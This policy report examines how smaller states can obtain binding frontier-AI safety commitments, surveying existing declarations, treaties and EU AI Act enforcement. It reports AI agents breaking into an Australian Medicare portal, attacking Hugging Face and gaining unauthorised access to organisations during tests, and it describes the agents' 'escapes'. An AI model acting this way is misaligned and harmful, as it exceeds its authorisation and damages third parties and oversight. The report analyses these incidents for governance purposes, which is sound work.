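# Binding international commitments on frontier AI safety: how smaller states can join or request them

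## What do smaller states want, and why can they not secure it alone?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training, testing and running them. At the end of 2026, a few companies in the United States and China do most of this work. Those two countries are the leading states, because their companies build frontier AI and their governments could restrain those companies. Every other country, from Germany and Japan to Sierra Leone, counts here as a smaller state. Some smaller states are middle powers, with a large enough market, or enough industry or expertise, to bargain with the United States or China on some points. All smaller states bear part of the risk from frontier AI but have little or no control over the work. Under an international commitment on frontier AI safety, a leading state or one of its companies would promise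 smaller states things such as warnings of accidents or the chance to test a model. Few of these promises would be worth much to smaller states unless they were binding.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had set it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health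 and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He said the agent had opened both public and non-public files, though apparently no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Still, the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

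The Australian government's main complaint was the delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach, about 54 days of which passed before it had recorded the incident and 29 after.

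OpenAI apparently broke no Australian rule by waiting to report the breach. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing ABC, reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law.

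If the law had required notice within, for example, three days of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. It could then have closed the hole in its server earlier, leaving less time for anyone else to find it. If the law had also named the office that must receive the notice, the government might have avoided much of its nine-day internal delay. A duty to notify would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet identified the breach. Only a further duty on OpenAI to monitor its own agents could have done that. Australia's systems had also missed the intrusion.

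OpenAI has since offered money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was checking its agents' test runs back to November 2025. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, also reported that Kwon supported mandatory breach reporting, in Australia and elsewhere. Until such a law exists, OpenAI can go back on these commitments.

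### The reach of domestic law

Australia is now writing that law. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and set up an advisory AI Safety Institute with no statutory powers. The government turned back towards legislation in July 2026, before it knew of the breach. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

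Penalties of this kind matter to a company that sells in Australia and hopes to build data centres there. They do much less about what happens before a model is released, which is when the Medicare breach occurred. A rule that only tested models may go on sale would not have applied to that model. Training and internal testing mostly take place abroad, and an Australian inspector has no power to enter a laboratory in California. The regulator can demand documents and fine a local subsidiary, but for evidence held in the United States it depends on the company's cooperation or on help from American authorities. The Australian government seems to recognise the problem. It is encouraging companies to train models onshore, which it believes would give its authorities more "access and influence", but few countries have that option.

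A product can also harm a state that never admitted it to its market. The agent reached the Medicare server over the internet, and no Australian customer was involved. Even if a country banned every foreign model from its market, an agent run elsewhere could still harm its hospitals or banks.

A duty to report deters silence only if a company that stays silent risks being found out. The Australians learned of the breach because OpenAI reviewed its own records and wrote to them. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites. That may well be true, but Australia has no obvious way to confirm it. A company that neither does business in Australia nor wants to would have even less reason to report a breach.

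A state that legislates alone also faces the political backlash alone. Cyprus Mail noted that the US government had already criticised Australia over its social media ban for children and other rules for technology companies. Australia is a wealthy middle power whose prime minister could take his complaint directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sierra Leone would have a harder time getting that access. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) concludes from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger together.

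### Where the computing capacity sits

The number of governments that could supervise frontier AI under their own law depends largely on where the computing hardware is located. An often-repeated set of figures puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Nicolas Miailhe used these figures without a source in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) and observed that many middle powers lack the computing power for rival frontier models. A slide from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), gives nearly the same figures and credits them to the US Federal Reserve and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The slide lists the EU's share as "< 5%", which is an upper limit, not an estimate.

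The American and Chinese figures probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which reports the same shares. It found that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of AI supercomputers by performance, and China around 15%. These are shares of the known machines in one dataset, well over a year old by the end of 2026. In a note using Epoch data up to July 2025, the Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

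Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a better figure for 2026, using customs records and domestic production data to track chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The American share of new capacity also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, gives 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026. The Chinese share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total through 2025, but the range is very wide.

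By contrast, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, credits China with more "intelligent computing capacity" than the United States, at about 39% of the global total to 31%, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). This category is probably broader than the chips Epoch follows. The dispute matters less for smaller states than it might seem, because it is mostly about the split between the two leaders. Together, the two countries hold 90% on the supercomputer count, 82% on Epoch's and 70% on the Chinese one.

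AI computing power is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting their machines in all countries. So even if a state has a large data centre on its soil, a foreign company may decide what runs there.

### Five things to ask for

A smaller state that wants more than it can get through its own laws might ask a leading state or a company for any of the following.

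1. Incident notice: OpenAI would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach within a fixed number of days of discovering it.
2. Test results: a company sends Japan's AI safety institute its findings on how well a new model can break into computer networks.
3. Testing before release: Canadian evaluators get several weeks with a model before the public does, and the company must answer their findings before it goes ahead.
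4. Limits on training or use: the United States promises that no company under its jurisdiction will give an agent in training unmonitored access to the open internet.
5. Compensation for damage: a company, or its home state, pays Kenya the cost of restoring hospital systems that one of the company's agents has disabled.

Australia's plans overlap with much of this list. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* gives the six obligations under consideration: safety controls at every stage of development and deployment, management of serious risks, prompt notice of incidents, access for independent assessors, published safety frameworks, and a response whenever standards change. Prompt notice is the easiest to obtain, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a law that requires it. Controls during development come close to a limit on training,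 and Australia would be regulating work that it mostly cannot see. None of the six obligations requires compensation. The proposed criminal offence would punish a negligent developer, but any fine would go to the Australian treasury rather than to those harmed, such as a damaged hospital.

### The terms of a bargain

A *binding commitment* is a promise that is unlawful to break. Political declarations and pledges in company blog posts are not binding commitments. *Verification* is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping its promise, for instance through inspections, instruments or access to records. A promise can be binding without any verification, and outsiders can check some safety measures far more easily than others.

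A *plurilateral agreement* is an agreement among some states of a wider group, which may let others join later. Under *open accession*, any state that accepts the stated terms can become a party. Without such a rule, existing members can turn newcomers away. Founders often also set a *critical mass*, the share of an activity that the parties must cover before the agreement takes effect or is worth having. On Epoch's figures, an agreement on AI training that left out the United States would not cover roughly 72% of the relevant computing power.

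A *most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause* is one state's promise to treat another no worse than it treats any third state. Suppose the United States gives Australia such a clause for incident notices, and later promises Japan a warning within 24 hours in return for Japanese help with testing. If the clause is unconditional, Australia also gets the 24-hour warning without giving anything in return. If it is conditional, Australia must first offer something equivalent to Japan's help, perhaps testers of its own.

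An *excludable benefit* is one the provider can give to some states and withhold from others. An incident warning is excludable, because the sender chooses the recipients. A safer model lowers the risk for everyone, including governments that contributed nothing, so each government has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for it.

### Joining and requesting

A smaller state can obtain a binding commitment in two ways. The first is to join an agreement that other states have made. The smaller state largely has to accept the existing text, and it takes on duties as well as rights, including a claim on every other party. Joining helps only if a suitable agreement exists, a leading state belongs to it or has bound itself in some other way, and the members admit newcomers.

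A smaller state can also request a promise directly from a leading state or a company, alone or with a few allies. Australia might ask Washington to require American laboratories to notify any foreign government whose systems their AI agents enter. A request needs no existing treaty, and the requesting state can draft terms that address its own concerns. But the other side can refuse, and any promise it makes covers only the states that asked, unless a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause extends it to others. Australia can bargain with its market and data-centre sites. A state with neither would do better to join an agreement with open membership, provided that someone else has already persuaded a leading state to sign it.

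## What commitments exist already, and which of them bind?

None of the eight instruments in the table below gives a smaller state a legal claim against the United States or China over frontier AI. Seven are political declarations or voluntary pledges. The eighth, a Council of Europe convention, is a treaty, but China has not signed it, and the United States has signed it but not ratified it, the step by which a signatory formally accepts a treaty as law.

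A text's name does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. AI companies made "commitments" in Seoul in 2024, and President Trump called his 2026 accord with six of them "morally binding", but no court could enforce either. Only the convention has all three of the usual features of a treaty, which are a procedure for ratification, a rule on when it enters into force, and duties that begin with the word "shall".

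| Instrument | Parties | Legal force | Who may join | What it says on frontier AI | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Political | No procedure | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm; states will cooperate on research | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20, some of them Chinese | Voluntary | Companies | Companies publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they cannot contain | No official body |
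| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU | Treaty; binds states that ratify, once in force | European members, 11 other negotiating states and the EU; the rest by invitation | No special rules; general duties to manage the risks of AI | Parties report to a joint conference |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Political | By endorsement | Little; mostly access to AI and its benefits | Nobody |
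| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Political | Leaders of any country | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September 2026 | US and China | Political, as announced | Nobody else | Talks on risks and benefits; a line for serious incidents | Nobody |
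| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six American companies | Voluntary | No procedure for states | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Auditors |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Political | No procedure | Shared evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Nobody |

The most widely signed of these texts require the least. In 2023 the British government got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which said that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm but did not oblige either country to do anything about it. The New Delhi text, issued at the close of India's AI summit in February 2026, has far more signatories and is mainly about access to AI.

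The Seoul commitments go furthest in substance. Each company promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, publish how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. That last promise is close to the limit on training that a smaller state might ask for. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. It can also rewrite its published framework at any time, and it owes no foreign government an explanation.

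The White House accord has a similar weakness. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). This means that neither the American nor the Australian government can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

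After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on what Trump now calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital in Nairobi, the announcement would not oblige either government to inform Kenya.

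### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Governments began signing its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Mexico, took part in the negotiations.

The convention is about human rights and democratic institutions. A party must take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to them, and must give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. It must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no provisions specific to the most capable models, and a party can meet its duties through laws it already has.

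Three features of the convention's scope matter for frontier AI, starting with its treatment of companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party declares when it joins whether it will apply the same obligations or address their risks through "other appropriate measures". Negotiators included this choice partly to keep the United States' support. The second option gives a government considerable freedom not to regulate its AI laboratories.

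The convention also excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. Frontier models increasingly have military and intelligence uses, and each party would be the first to judge what its own security requires.

The third limit is that the convention does not cover research and development of systems that are not yet available for use, unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could have mattered if the United States and Australia had both been parties when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Australia could reasonably have argued that the convention applied even though OpenAI was running the agent internally, because an agent with open internet access can reach people's medical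 records, which affects their right to privacy.

Winning that argument would not have helped it much. The closest thing to a duty to warn is in Article 25, which requires parties, but only "as appropriate", to exchange useful information about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The article sets no deadline, so the American government could have waited as long as OpenAI did. It would also have needed to know about the breach, and the convention does not require companies to report to their own governments.

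Enforcement is light. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a report and make recommendations, but it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on.

Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations can sign and ratify the convention. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay could therefore join on their own initiative. Kenya, Singapore and Sierra Leone took no part, so they need an invitation from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. The Committee can issue one only after the convention has entered into force and all existing parties have agreed, so any single party can keep a newcomer out.

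The convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. In its first year it received more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications. It is uncertain whether the fifth ratification has arrived as of December 2026, but the register kept by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office would show this. Entry into force would change little for a smaller state that wants promises from a leading state. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but Trump's hostility to international controls makes ratification very unlikely. Unless it ratifies, the United States has at most a signatory's duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

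### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The call began with a text message, to which Støre said Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes that his country would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The two-page call makes three requests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

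1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
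3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The first request is for companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but it doesn't identify who would make the testing mandatory. The third has attracted the most attention, partly because Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. That agency inspects nuclear plants under legally binding agreements with the states concerned. The call is only for states to explore whether a similar institution could exist for AI.

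Some early coverage gave the leaders' call more force than it has. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, said the leaders urged "binding safety measures". That fairly describes what they want from others, but they took on no obligations themselves. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly noted that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime.

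Reports also disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo are both from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the same figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission the next day, probably because Finland appears twice. The figure of 31 is the number of countries whose leaders took part in a follow-up meeting that Norway and Finland held online on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), which cites the Norwegian government. It includes Romania, whose foreign minister attended but which was not on the September list. The call remains open for endorsement,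 and the number of signatories may have grown since September.

The signatories are all exposed to AI's risks. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore joined because these risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. Reporter.gr observes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI, and that many analysts expect little from a standards body without American and Chinese backing. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch.

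According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the timing, but his remedy depends on two governments that have power over the companies. Moldova and Kenya, which both signed the call, have no such power over a laboratory in San Francisco and would have to hope that Brussels or Washington prosecuted on their behalf.

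The October meeting gave experts the job of examining how to make AI safer and discussing possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania offered to contribute through thematic groups. Political calls usually become draft texts through expert work like this, though they can also stay at this stage for years.

### The Paris Declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the same document as governments. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The French presidency (Élysée) published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which other governments call the Paris Declaration.

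The list of signatories changed in the first days. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine of each. The countries are the original six, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI is no longer listed.

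Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed in Paris. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya did not, and neither did the European Commission. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed Trump's accord in September but not Macron's declaration. No Chinese company signed.

The verbs in the declaration vary in strength. Signatories "commit" to some things and only "recognize" others. The table below sorts the text by the five requests a smaller state might make of a leading state or a company.

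| Request | What signatories commit or agree to | What they only recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Information sharing, reporting and early warning in general | The value of timely reports on serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Test results | Publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository | The role of existing evaluation networks in making results comparable |
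| Testing before release | Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate", in line with existing practice | Nothing further |
| Limits on training or use | Developers build mechanisms to shut down models, including in training and internal use | The importance of real-time monitoring and rigorous internal testing |
| Compensation | Nothing | The need for laws that clarify accountability for large-scale damage, including across borders |

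The promise about shutdowns covers "training and internal use", the stage at which the Medicare breach happened. But it would not have prevented that breach, because OpenAI did not know at the time that there was anything to stop. The monitoring that might have alerted the company is in the right-hand column.

On incidents, the declaration names no deadline or recipient, so it promises less than OpenAI's own pledge in October to notify affected parties immediately. Governments do commit to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. If a company stays silent, a tip from an employee might be an affected state's next best source of information.

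The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, but this adds little where national standards are weak. For an American laboratory, the most obvious authority is the American government, which has favoured voluntary arrangements. A signatory such as Canada could adopt strong standards of its own and hold companies to the promise, but the declaration gives it no means of enforcing those standards outside Canada.

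According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA argued for such limits in 2025, when it co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its complaint accurately describes the text, which does not identify any model that a company must not train or release and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Macron publicly defended the declaration by saying it had obtained commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing of alerts, and the responsibility of developers. That does not really answer CeSIA, since a government can obtain a commitment without having any way to enforce it. However, LawZero, the AI safety research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the declaration.

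A defender of these commitments could add that companies would have refused to sign anything with penalties, and that a published promise at least lets outsiders see when a company has broken it. The second argument holds for promises to publish standardised test results, because anyone would notice if they were missing. It is less convincing for shutdown mechanisms, which a foreign government cannot observe.

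### Washington, Beijing and London

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes its statements from September. Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Trump also explained why he wanted no deeper cooperation with China than the incident channel: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

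That is a reason for a leader to refuse to share technology or accept limits on it. It applies less well to incident warnings, which barely reduce the sender's lead, and the administration has accepted such warnings with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel before the summit, according to Berkowitz. In November he also took part in the Paris discussions, although the United States did not sign. His presence suggests that the administration will listen to other governments on AI safety, and perhaps that it prefers to work through the Treasury and with partners of its choosing, but it is not evidence that the administration is willing to be bound.

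At the G7 summit at Evian in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. Under such a scheme, the US government would decide which countries count as trusted and could later reverse that decision.

China has declared more support for international rules. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called in the same Security Council meeting for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China, as an attempt to force countries to pick sides. Chinese diplomats risk little by supporting a UN framework for now, because one that requires consensus cannot be created while the United States objects. China did not sign the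 September call or the Paris Declaration, both of which came from groups led by Western governments. A smaller state could reasonably test China's declared support by asking Beijing for something specific, such as notice of incidents at Chinese laboratories.

The British government has placed itself between these camps. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Stanciuc. Britain had not signed the call that appeared the same week, but it signed the Paris Declaration. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other. They also promised closer contact on testing between Britain's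 AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart.

The G20 is attractive because the United States and China are both members. However, its leaders issue communiqués, which are not treaties, and they do so by consensus, so Trump could block the text. Most smaller states are also outside the group. Norway, which started the September call, has no seat of its own, and neither does Singapore or Sierra Leone. If Burnham obtains an agreement, its value to these states will depend on whether it lets non-members join.

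### What the UN bodies can do

Every state can take part in the UN process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the Dialogue first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, with all 193 member states invited and the panel's first report to discuss.

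The Global Dialogue on AI Governance can compare national policies, air disagreements and publish its co-chairs' summary of what participants said, but it cannot adopt rules that bind a state or a company. Proposals for it are more ambitious than its mandate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests six products, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a mechanism to make national regulations fit together. The centre expects this work to take several years. Even then, the products would only be guidance unless states turned them into law.

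The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities and write an annual report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They can also issue shorter briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies. The panel may not inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it relies on companies to volunteer facts that only they hold. Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute when he welcomed the panel's first thematic brief in September, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

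The panel may still be the most useful resource available to a government with few specialists. Sierra Leone could cite the panel's findings in a negotiation without relying on a company's or an American agency's account. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, so the findings may carry less weight in Washington than elsewhere.

Some governments want the UN to go further. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, Reporter.gr reports. Guterres has backed the September call and its proposal for an institution. Neither he nor the General Assembly can impose an institution on a state that refuses it, and the United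 States has already said it would refuse.

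## What can smaller states offer or withhold?

A leading state has little reason to bind itself unless doing so brings it a benefit or prevents a loss. Smaller states control six things that might matter to Washington, Beijing or AI companies: access to their markets, the equipment and memory that go into AI chips, sites and power for data centres, researchers, testing expertise, and votes. Governments can threaten to withhold the first three, while the other three are mostly useful as offers.

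### Market access

The European Union already uses its market in this way. Its AI Act imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. These duties are legally binding, unlike the pledges and declarations that companies have signed since 2023. A company can avoid them only by staying out of a market of some 450 million people.

Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act has a separate category for the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under *Article 55*, providers of these models must also:

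1. evaluate the model by up-to-date standard methods, which include adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its hardware against attack.

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission expects these companies to address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. So the EU has obtained by law much of what a smaller state might request: notice of incidents, some test results, and a duty to test. The duty to reduce risks from development could also work as a mild limit on training. Article 55 does not cover compensation.

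A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also examine a model and restrict its access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

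### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

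OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because, over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

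On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). As with the Medicare breach, even a reporting duty backed by heavy fines does not help until the company has noticed the incident.

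The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

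It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin notes that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it expressly includes risks from development. But the argument is strongest when the company already sells the model. A model that the company never releases might fall outside the law, however much damage its agents do.

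The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build up the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter.

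States outside the EU get some of the benefits of EU rules but not others. If a company trains its agents more carefully to comply with those rules, Australia and Sierra Leone are safer too. But incident reports can be withheld from outsiders, and companies send them to European authorities, not to the governments of Australia or Sierra Leone.

### Combining markets

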